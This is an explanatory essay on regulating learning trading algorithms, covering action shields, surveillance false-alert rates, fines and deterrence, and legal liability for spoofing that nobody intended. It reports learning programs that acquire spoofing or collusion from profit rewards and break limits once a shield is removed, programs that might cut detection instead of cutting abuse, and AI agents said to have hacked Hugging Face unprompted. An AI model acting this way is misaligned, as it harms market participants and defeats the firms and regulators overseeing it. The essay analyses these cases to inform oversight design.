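A designer can also apply the checks while the program learns. One method is masking, which removes forbidden actions before the program chooses. In Q-learning, the program then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated value. The currency trader in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) works this way, using a list of the actions allowed in the current state.

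Some forbidden outcomes happen several steps after an action, so the designer needs a model of what each action may lead to. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that must cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. The designer defines the danger formally, software computes the risk of every action in every state, and the mask removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1%. This works because the grid's rules are known, but nobody has a comparable model of how other traders will react to an order.

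Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, used a related method for trading. Their program chooses freely, and a "shield" then changes any forbidden order to the nearest permitted one. The program had one day to sell 100,000 shares on two simulated exchanges. Each minute it proposed a quantity v and a lowest acceptable price p for each exchange, and the shield replaced them with

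v* = min(v, αV)

p* = max(p, (1 − β)P)

Here V is an estimate of the exchange's trading volume in that minute, and P is the best bid. The main experiments set α, the largest permitted share of volume, at 10%. Borjigin and He suggest 0.5% for β, the largest permitted discount. Suppose V is 5,000 shares, P is $10.00 and the program proposes selling 750 shares at $9.80 or better. The shield changes this to 500 shares at $9.95. During training, the program also lost some reward whenever it proposed a forbidden order.

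The limits cost very little. Over 100 simulated days, the shielded program sold at an average of 2.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent) below the starting price, compared with 2.05 for a program without the shield. The difference, $10 on a sale worth $1 million, was not statistically significant. The program without the shield broke a limit 1.7 times a day on average, while the shielded program never did, as follows from its design. The other violation counts are less reliable, because the results also give zero for a strategy that sold everything at once and took almost all of a minute's volume.

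The program had not learned to stay within the limit without the shield. When Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through one run, the program soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the old cap, because the market was busy and the extra sales were profitable. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported a similar result outside finance. After the shields were removed, programs trained with them committed more safety violations than programs trained without them. A likely reason is that the shield blocks a program's mistakes during training, so the program never learns to avoid them. A firm that uses this method therefore needs to keep the shield on permanently.

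The method also needs a rule that a computer can evaluate from the proposed action and the information available at that moment. A volume cap meets this condition, given a reasonable estimate of the volume. A ban on spoofing meets it only if the designer adds the program's recent orders to the state and specifies which histories to forbid. Even if the state records only whether each message is an order or a cancellation and whether it is for buying or selling, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of twenty messages. Byrd instead used a trained recognizer, which made suspicious sequences less likely but could not guarantee their absence.

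A much simpler solution for some programs is to allow them only to sell. Borjigin and He's program had this restriction, so it could not trade with itself or post a decoy order to buy. A firm that wants to sell a million shares for a pension fund loses almost nothing by imposing the same restriction, which makes the usual form of spoofing impossible for that program. A market maker cannot do this because it has to quote on both sides of the book.

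## What do surveillance and penalties change?

Unlike a check on a single order, surveillance can examine a whole sequence of orders, but only after the trading is over. Any penalty usually follows years later. A manager can worry about a fine years in advance, but the fine has no effect on a program that learns from its trading results unless someone builds it into the reward.

### From an order to an investigation

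Suppose a trader in the US uses a large decoy order to help fill a small one. Her broker and the exchange must report every order, trade and cancellation to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. A case against her would then develop roughly like this:

1. The database links the reports about each order into what FINRA (2026) calls a "lifecycle", which follows the order from its creation through any exchanges that the broker sent it to.
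2. Software at FINRA or an exchange searches the linked records for patterns such as layering and raises an alert.
3. An analyst compares the alert with the trader's other orders and the state of the order book at the time.
4. If no innocent explanation fits, investigators find out who the customer was and ask for messages, testimony and code.
5. FINRA or the exchange disciplines its member, or the SEC brings a case.

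The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2012 because existing records were not good enough to reconstruct the order books from the day of the May 2010 flash crash. Trading in a single share can involve many of the country's 29 exchanges and roughly 40 other trading systems, so one exchange's records cover only part of that trading. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The 2016 plan had anticipated less than a tenth of that.

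The CAT's records don't cover futures, so they would not include Coscia's and Sarao's trades. The SEC has also let the exchanges remove customers' names and addresses for privacy reasons, so investigators still identify traders through an older system of requests to brokers. The CAT also doesn't include the programs that sent the orders or the rewards used to train them.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and FINRA and to pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would send substantially the same data as before, and that the public can comment until January 25, 2027.

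The EU and the UK rely more on firms to make the first check for suspicious trading. The Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own version, requires trading venues and professional trading firms to monitor orders and trades and to report suspicious ones without delay. The firm's own compliance staff review each alert first, then either dismiss it or send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). A firm that trades with its own money may therefore have to report its own program, although the exchange may also report it.

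The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025. Only 679 concerned manipulation, and nearly all the rest concerned insider dealing. It also received 302 "market observations", a separate kind of report, and nearly 200 of those concerned manipulation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The difference may be because a broker can easily notice a client who bought shares just before a takeover, but often sees only part of a manipulative pattern.

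The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), an answer to a freedom of information request, describes the next stage, in which staff aim to assess each report within 30 days and then either close it or open a preliminary review to gather more information. In 2024 the whole process took 80 days on average, and on September 30, 2025 the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open. The consultancy ACA Global, in *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*, says that more than 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations start with a STOR.

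### Why most alerts are false

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alerts if the abuse it looks for is rare. Suppose surveillance software examines a million short sequences of orders a day, and 100 of them are spoofing. The software catches 99% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sequences. It therefore flags 99 spoofing sequences and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of its 10,098 alerts are false.

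In general, if p is the share of sequences that are abusive, s the share of abuse that the detector catches and f the share of innocent sequences that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

When spoofing is very rare (small p), the false-positive rate f affects the share of alerts that are real far more than the detection rate s does. If surveillance already catches 99 of 100 spoofs, catching the last one adds only one real alert, while reducing f can remove many false ones.

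| Innocent sequences flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 199 | 99 | 50% |

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take about 210 analysts working eight-hour days, and those in the second about 23. A firm that can't afford that many will probably make the detector less sensitive, so that it raises fewer false alerts but also misses more abuse.

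Test results can understate the share of alerts that would be false in a market where manipulation is rare. In Luo and colleagues' test of AI monitors, half the trades were manipulative, and Claude Fable flagged about a quarter of the innocent ones. At the same error rate, in a market where one trade in 10,000 was manipulative, virtually every alert would be false.

Surveillance staff can identify spoofers more reliably by comparing accounts rather than single sequences. If an honest trader sends 10,000 sequences, the 1% detector would flag about 100. If a trader spoofs in half of 10,000 sequences, it would flag about 5,000, which is hard to attribute to chance. John Redman's team at the Intercontinental Exchange compared Coscia with other traders in a similar way. The method works less well when a lawful strategy resembles the abuse, because the same honest firm then receives all the false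 alerts. Madison Tyler's arbitrage program, for example, would have stood out on almost any measure of cancellations.

### What regulators do with AI

Several regulators said in 2026 that they were using AI in supervision or planned to. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). He has also promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for its views on AI in derivatives markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). In Europe, ESMA's executive director, Natasha Cazenave, spoke at a Paris conference about the agency's ambitions for AI and the obstacles to them (Paperjam, *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies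 already using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

In a draft speech for October 22, 2026, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said AI agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would still make the difficult judgments (EconoTimes, *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, 2026).

Reviewing alerts may well be the more useful application of AI, given how many alerts are false. Suppose a model reviews the 10,098 alerts in the example, discarding 95% of the false ones and keeping 95% of the real ones. That leaves about 594 alerts, 94 of them real, which a dozen analysts could handle. This assumes that the model makes different mistakes from the detector. If both wrongly flag the same market makers, the model will remove far fewer false alerts.

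AI that reads traders' messages would help mainly with designed violations. Athena's emails about "gravy" were the core of the case against it, and a language model could probably have found them in a large archive. When a program has learned to spoof, there may be no such email.

### When does a penalty outweigh the gain?

The usual argument for fines treats misconduct as a bet. Let G be the gain, F the fine on top of giving the gain back, and p the probability of being caught and punished. The misconduct doesn't pay, on average, if

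p × (G + F) > G

Suppose a firm can make £1 million by spoofing and has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case it forfeits the profit and pays a fine. To make spoofing unprofitable on average, the forfeited profit and the fine must together exceed £10 million, so the fine must exceed £9 million. With a £2 million fine, the expected loss is 10% of £3 million, or £300,000, so spoofing is still profitable on average. Doubling the chance of being caught would halve the necessary total to £5 million.

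Delaying the penalty weakens the threat further. If the firm can earn 10% a year on its money and pays five years later, the total payment has to rise from £10 million to about £16.1 million to have the same effect.

Nobody knows p, the probability that a manipulator is penalized, because estimating it requires knowing how much manipulation goes undetected. It has probably fallen for US futures, since *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the CFTC's staffing and enforcement actions have dropped steeply during the second Trump administration. The size of the penalty is easier to compare with the gain. Virtu's €5 million fine equaled about ten months of earnings from its arbitrage program and the program's variants in the 27 shares that the AMF studied. A firm certain to receive such a fine could still have profited by running the program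 for a year.

The calculation also leaves out prison, dismissal, legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation, which may deter people more than the fine does. Coscia, for example, went to prison.

In November 2026 the FCA raised its minimum penalty for serious market abuse by individuals from £100,000 to £150,000, as Professional Adviser's *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (2026) reports. The FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual updates* (2026), the consultation paper that proposed the change, says the old figure dated from 2010 and the increase roughly matches inflation since then. The minimum applies at levels 4 and 5 of the FCA's five-level scale, where it usually places deliberate abuse. It covers people both inside and outside the financial industry. The final penalty can be lower, for example if the person settles or would suffer serious financial hardship,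 and such reductions are "not unusual".

If the chance of being caught is 10%, the minimum fine of £150,000 outweighs gains of up to about £16,700, compared with £11,100 under the old minimum. The FCA can impose fines well above the minimum, and can increase a penalty that would be too small to deter a wealthy person.

The minimum does not apply to firms, whose fines follow a separate procedure. It also does little about learned violations. An engineer whose program learned to spoof without her knowledge has not deliberately committed abuse, so the FCA would have less reason to place her conduct at level 4 or 5, if it held her responsible at all.

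### Why a fine may never reach the algorithm

Deterrence assumes that whoever chooses the conduct also expects the penalty, which was true of Coscia. A penalty deters a learning program only if it lowers the program's reward, and for several reasons it usually won't.

First, penalties come years after the trading. Athena's closing trades ended in December 2009, and the firm settled in October 2014, almost five years later. The AMF fined Virtu in December 2015, more than six years after the trading it examined. Suppose a learning program makes one decision a second and applies a discount factor δ of 0.9999 at every step. The table shows the discounted value, at the moment of the offending order, of a $1 million fine, the amount Athena paid.

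| When the fine arrives | Weight in the objective |
|---|---|
| One minute later | $994,000 |
| One hour later | $698,000 |
| One trading day later | $96,000 |
| One trading week later | $8 |
| Five years later | Effectively nothing |

A designer could choose a δ closer to 1, but the program would still have to incur a fine to learn from it. Byrd's simulated market had no regulator, so his spoofing trader could have trained there for ten thousand days without being fined.

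Even if a firm subtracted a fine from its trading program's reward, the program would probably learn to avoid the wrong action. If the firm subtracted $1 million on the day it settled, a Q-learning program would learn to avoid whatever it had done just before, perhaps an ordinary sale. More likely, the firm would have replaced the program years earlier, and the fine would reach a version that had never placed the orders that led to it.

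A designer can get around this by subtracting the expected penalty from the program's reward each time it breaks the rules. Suppose the firm thinks that 50,000 spoofing sequences would bring a 10% chance of losing £12 million, which is an expected cost of £24 per sequence. If each sequence earns £20, subtracting £24 leaves a reward of −£4, and the program learns to stop spoofing.

But the training software has to identify which sequences to penalize, so the designer needs a detector, which has the same base-rate problem. If 99% of the flagged sequences are innocent, nearly all the penalties fall on lawful trading, and the program may learn to avoid useful behavior that merely resembles spoofing. If the penalty equals the expected fine, the program can also raise its reward either by spoofing less or by making detection less likely. Athena's managers responded to the same incentive when they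 kept their orders small enough to escape scrutiny. Applying the full penalty for the conduct is safer, whatever the chance that a regulator would notice.

Charges that an exchange collects promptly, such as Euronext's penalty for sending too many orders per trade, don't have this problem. However, such a fee applies equally to a spoofer and to a market maker who cancels just as often.

### How surveillance changes the program anyway

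Surveillance can still constrain a learning program through the people who run it. After an alert, compliance staff question the traders, who may switch the program off, remove some of the actions it can take, or change the reward and retrain it. Over several versions, this works like a second, slower round of training in which people add the penalty that the original objective left out.

A firm's own surveillance can lead it to withdraw a spoofing program much sooner than a fine would. In the EU, RTS 6 requires that surveillance system to produce usable alerts by the end of the next trading day, so a firm that acted on them could withdraw the program within days.

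Firms don't always act when they learn of a problem with their algorithms. Athena's chief technology officer treated Nasdaq's warning as a threat to a profitable strategy, and Getco's flickering orders continued for more than a year after the firm found the fault. In both cases the people in charge knew enough to intervene. A learning program would have kept trading the same way for as long as they left it running.

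The problem with Byrd's steered learners also arises when a firm keeps retraining a program until the alerts stop. The alerts may have stopped only because the detector no longer recognizes what the program is doing, so the firm needs a second detector that was not used in the retraining.

Investigators examining a case years later will need to know which version of the program sent the orders. RTS 6 requires firms to record what each material change to their trading software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Firms in the EU must also keep their analysis of suspicious orders for five years, including their reasons for not reporting an order.

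Investigators can learn much about a program with fixed instructions from these records. For a learning program, an entry such as "retrained on March 3" is of little use unless the firm has also kept the reward, the training data or simulator, the list of possible actions and the trained program itself. With those, an investigator could rerun the training with one thing changed, as researchers do, and find out whether the spoofing came from the reward or from something an employee had added.

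## Who answers for a violation that nobody intended?

When a trading program learns to spoof without being told to, whether anyone is liable depends on which rule the authorities invoke and which days they examine. Suppose a firm trained a program to trade futures for profit minus a small charge per message, much as Byrd did, and investigators who rerun the training find that the spoofing came from the reward alone. Nobody noticed the spoofing for forty trading days, while the program made $1.6 million. Then the exchange sent an alert. The head of trading read it, understood what the program was doing and left it running for ten more days, during which it made another $400,000.

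### One program under four rules

The US spoofing provision applies only if a person meant to cancel the order when placing it, and recklessness is not enough. The engineer gave the program the ability to cancel orders, but every engineer who builds a market-making program does the same, so this doesn't by itself show intent. US law normally treats what employees do and intend at work as the company's own. For the first forty days no employee intended these cancellations, so there is no intent to attribute to the firm. Prosecutors can't charge the program either, since it isn't a legal person.

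From day 41 the head of trading knows that the program posts large orders so that it can cancel them. A prosecutor could argue that he now intends the cancellations, and the provision does not also require an intent to mislead. This gives a firm some reason not to look closely at its own program. US courts limit the advantage of not looking by treating a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it.

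Fraud law sets a lower bar. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, explains that the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids using a manipulative device intentionally or recklessly, but still presupposes a person with the required state of mind. That person need not have wanted to spoof. A manager is reckless if the danger was so obvious that he must have been aware of it. After Byrd's 2022 results, a firm would struggle to call spoofing unforeseeable if it had trained its program among simulated traders who react to orders, let it post and cancel large orders, and never tested it for spoofing. A firm that had tested carefully, but whose detector missed the pattern, would have a good defence.

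The CFTC requires the firms registered with it to supervise their trading diligently, and it can penalize an inadequate system or a careless supervisor without proving that anyone meant to spoof. Knight Capital paid $12 million under the SEC's equivalent rule for stockbrokers, over orders that nobody wanted. But a firm that had sensible checks and acted on the first alert may have met this duty even if its program misled other traders for forty days. A firm that trades futures only for itself may not be registered, in which case the duty doesn't apply.

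Under the EU's effects standard, the regulator would have to show that the orders were likely to mislead, as the AMF did in Virtu's case. The regulation also covers individuals who took part in the decision to trade, though it is unclear what that means when the program chose the orders. Intent still matters in criminal law, because the EU requires its members to criminalize manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

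| Rule | What the authorities must prove | Likely defendant | Days 1–40 | Days 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing provision | Intent to cancel when the order was placed | Head of trading, and the firm through him | Probably fails | Strong case |
| US futures fraud rule | A manipulative scheme, used intentionally or recklessly | The firm and whoever approved the program | Depends on how the firm tested it | Strong case |
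| US duty to supervise | An inadequate system or a lack of diligence | The firm, if registered | Depends on the firm's controls | Strong case |
| EU effects standard | Orders likely to mislead | The firm | Strong case | Strong case |

### How large is the gap?

Several lawyers and researchers have argued that manipulation law fails when no human intends the scheme. Michael Wellman, one of the researchers whose simulated trader learned to move a benchmark, told the US Senate in 2023 that much of the law depends on intent. He said it "is unclear" how the law would apply to an algorithm that learns manipulation by itself (University of Michigan, *Senate testimony AI risks to the financial sector*, 2023). In a February 2025 speech quoted by Fishman (2025), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that AI agents told to maximize profit might converge on coordinated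 manipulation.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, has developed the legal argument in a five-part series that includes an article titled "The vanishing defendant". In another article, quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, he writes that manipulation doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". A learning program has no such intent in the legal sense, and its makers intended only to make money. Other traders lose as much as they would to a human spoofer, but there may be nobody to charge.

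The argument is right about the spoofing provision during the first forty days, and about prison, but it goes too far if it means that nobody is liable for anything. A firm that ignored an obvious danger would be liable for recklessness, one with poor controls would be liable for failing to supervise, and both would be liable under the EU standard. None of these rules would cover a careful firm in the US whose program spoofs before anyone could reasonably have noticed. That firm might keep its $1.6 million, and the traders it misled would have no obvious claim against it.

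How often this happens will depend partly on what counts as careful. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* reports that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has warned its members about poorly designed objectives in AI agents. Each warning and published experiment makes it harder for a firm to claim it had no reason to test.

### What could replace intent?

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no human had told them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in the markets, and whether there is a substitute for scienter, a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime. In his series, he suggests asking which system produced the outcome and who put it into the market. He wants Congress to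 settle the matter soon and avoid the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used for crypto, according to Davis Polk (2026).

Courts may not need an entirely new concept to deal with violations that nobody intended. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never simply meant a person's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies, and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction.

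This idea could be measurable in a trading program. The market maker in the earlier worked example holds one share and has a penalty α of 0.05 cents for holding inventory. After she posts a decoy order to buy, her expected result is 0.54 cents if nobody trades against it and 0.32 cents if somebody does. After she posts an honest order to sell, it is 1.00 cent if the order fills and −0.28 cents if it doesn't. An investigator with the trained program could make the same comparison for its orders. If the program consistently places and then cancels orders that are worth more to it unfilled, that comes close to an "intent to cancel".

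This test would produce errors in both directions. Some exchanges have required market makers to quote even when they would rather not trade, and those quotes are also worth more to them unfilled. García Arenas's model, on the other hand, includes manipulative orders that the trader is happy to have filled. The test also doesn't establish who is responsible, since a court would still have to attribute the program's preference to the firm, as it attributes an employee's intent.

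The same difficulty arises with collusion, which may involve neither intent nor a conversation. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally acted only on evidence of intent or conversation, because they assume people can rarely sustain collusion without either. He says this approach may have to change because simulated algorithms did sustain collusion that way. He does not specify a replacement, and one is hard to find. A ban on unusually small orders would also catch competitive traders. A regulator could instead test whether the program retaliates against a simulated rival that trades more heavily, but that would miss collusion that arises from the learning bias.

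*The Agentic Regulator* puts the emphasis on control and largely leaves aside the question of blame. It proposes four layers of oversight, some of them run by AI agents. For a program that might learn to spoof, they would work roughly like this:

1. A detector beside the program discourages suspicious sequences, stops the program if necessary and records every intervention in a log that nobody can alter.
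2. A second detector combines orders from all the firm's programs, in case several of them spoof together and none looks suspicious alone.
3. The regulator's own software looks for patterns across firms and refers them to human investigators.
4. Independent auditors check that the other layers work.

The third layer would monitor trading across firms, which no single firm can see. But the spoofing example only describes how existing research could fit into the design. Nobody ran the four layers together in a market, simulated or real. The proposal adapts its detectors from experiments such as Byrd's, and if all the layers use versions of the same detector, they could all miss the same violations. The proposal calls for diverse components, which would reduce this risk.

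The log might matter more for liability than the detectors, because it would show when the firm had reason to know about the spoofing. In the example, that date is the difference between a doubtful case and a strong one.

### Would liability without fault drive out market makers?

If misleading orders break the rules regardless of the firm's intent, a market maker who constantly cancels orders for good reasons has cause to worry. Suppose she earns one cent a share on 10 million shares a year, or $100,000, and sees a 5% chance each year of a $1 million fine for a pattern she could not have foreseen. The expected cost is $50,000 a year. To cover it, she has to charge other investors another half a cent a share, or she may stop quoting. Virtu made a similar complaint when it said it could not have known that the AMF would object to its arbitrage.

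Europe provides some evidence against the worry. It has used an effects standard for years, yet ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception there, so the rule has evidently not driven automated market makers away. But fines like Virtu's are rare, so European firms may see the risk of one as far below 5%, and nobody knows how much more they would have quoted under a different rule.

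A regulator could also base the size of the penalty partly on the firm's fault. In the example, the firm might have to return the $1.6 million even if it had been careful, but be fined only for recklessness or poor supervision. An honest market maker who gained nothing from misleading anyone would then owe little. Getco, whose flickering orders earned it nothing, received a fine less than a tenth as large as Virtu's.

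Having to give back the profit would not be enough by itself to make the firm test thoroughly for spoofing. At a 10% chance of detection, the firm expects to lose only $160,000, while a thorough test costs $300,000. The firm needs a separate reason to run the test, such as a fine for skipping it.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, wants authorities to seek higher penalties for misconduct involving AI and to show leniency to firms that tried to prevent it, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*. He borrows the idea of a "culpability score" from US sentencing guidelines, in which a good compliance program lowers the penalty. Critics of making policy through enforcement say it leaves firms uncertain and treats similar violations differently. Lin accepts that regulators would have to publish clear guidance first. Market makers would probably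 value this guidance more than the leniency, because they would know in advance which tests regulators expected.

### When the customer brings the agent

In the cases so far, one firm trained the program, ran it and kept the profit. Robinhood divides these roles. Since May 2026 its customers have been able to connect another company's AI agent to a separate account, where it can trade for them. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers. Finder puts the number at about 200,000, with $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

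Robinhood states in *Put institutional power to work* that customers assume all risk for the agents' orders, and that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. According to its *Agentic Trading overview*, all investment decisions are the customer's. Customers approve each agent trade by default and can switch this off, but a separate agreement requires them to confirm every order themselves when they use Robinhood's own assistant.

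Suppose Carol puts $5,000 into such an account, switches off the approvals and tells her agent to make as much money as it can. The agent starts posting buy orders and cancelling them as soon as its small sell orders fill.

According to LexBlog, the terms suggest that Carol would be responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation. But a contract between Carol and Robinhood can only settle which of them bears the losses. A clause that treats the agent's decisions as hers is not evidence that she meant to deceive anyone, so she would probably not be liable under a standard that requires intent. This might be true even if she approved each order, because she would see the orders one at a time and none would look wrong on its own.

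The agent's developer is less directly involved in the trade and may never learn of it. LexBlog compares the developer to people who write crypto protocols, whose liability for what others do with the software was still unsettled after years of litigation.

The broker is the easiest party to hold responsible, because its duties to regulators don't depend on its terms with customers. Robinhood can decline to supervise the agents, but brokers must still watch for manipulative orders, whether a person or a program sends them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists trade execution agents among the types of AI agent, and FINRA considers its rules to apply whatever technology a broker uses. The CFTC's staff took a similar position on AI in December 2024, but LexBlog notes that their advisory did not explain how rules that require intent would work.

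The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said more broadly that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). It is less clear who deployed Carol's agent, because the broker provided the account, another company provided the model, and Carol connected them. A blogger raises this objection in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). The broker's claim to be a bystander has since weakened, because Robinhood now also lets customers choose a model and set up an agent inside its own app.

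In a June letter led by Foster and Sherman (2026), a group of House Democrats asked Atkins whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, and what liability AI developers have. They requested answers by July 31, but the blogger could find no public reply by August 13.

A single $5,000 account can't place a very large decoy order, but an agent managing 10,000 such accounts could place $50 million of similar orders at once. None of the customers would have agreed to coordinate, and each order might be harmless alone. Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk of herding or manipulation by agents with similar training or objectives.

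If Carol had told her agent to post decoys, the violation would be designed, and her instruction would be on record. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The company describes this as a way to resolve disputes, but the same records could help a prosecutor as Athena's emails helped the SEC. If a customer asked only for profit, the records would contain no such instruction to use as evidence.

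### Which violations become cases?

This difference in evidence affects which violations the public hears about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms commit 1,000 violations, of which 300 are designed, 500 are by-products and 200 are learned. Where the law requires intent, suppose regulators can prove it from emails, testimony or code for 20% of the designed violations, but for only 1% of the others. They bring 60 cases about designed violations and 7 about the rest. About 90% of the published cases involve design, although only 30% of the violations did.

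The published cases can't reveal the true proportion of violations that were designed. If 900 of the 1,000 violations had been designed, about 99% of the cases would involve design, and it would be hard to tell 99% from 90% with only a few dozen cases. US spoofing cases therefore can't establish that algorithms break rules only when people tell them to, because the law counts trading as spoofing only if someone intended it.

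If this explanation is right, cases under rules that don't require intent should look different, and the best-known ones do.

| Case | Did the main charge require intent or recklessness? | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Yes | Designed |
| Athena | Yes | Designed |
| CLS Global | Yes | Designed |
| Virtu | No | Mostly by-product |
| Getco | No | Mostly software fault |
| Knight Capital | No | Software fault |
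| Citigroup in London, 2022 | No | Trader's typing error, let through by weak controls |

The French cases are the most useful comparison because, like Coscia's, they concerned orders that misled other traders. The AMF neither had nor needed a message in which anyone at Madison Tyler asked for a false picture of the market. In the US, a prosecutor would have had to rebut Virtu's argument that it wanted every order to trade at the time it placed them. Without a message like that, a spoofing case would probably have failed or never been brought. Thakkar's trial supports this view, since prosecutors could not prove what he knew and obtained no conviction.

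Seven famous cases are not a random sample, and the two French ones concern trading between 2009 and 2012. The AMF noticed Madison Tyler only because it was investigating someone else in the same order books. The comparison is decent evidence that an intent standard hides violations that arise as by-products of optimization, but it can't show how many there are.

It provides even less information about learned violations, since neither French case involved one. Such violations may have been rare, because none of the Dutch firms the AFM surveyed in 2022 used reinforcement learning. But an effects standard also gives a regulator less reason to ask how the conduct arose. South Korea's regulator fined Citadel Securities without having to establish whether anyone had designed its algorithm to move prices. The published finding could have looked the same if a program had learned to move prices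 by itself.
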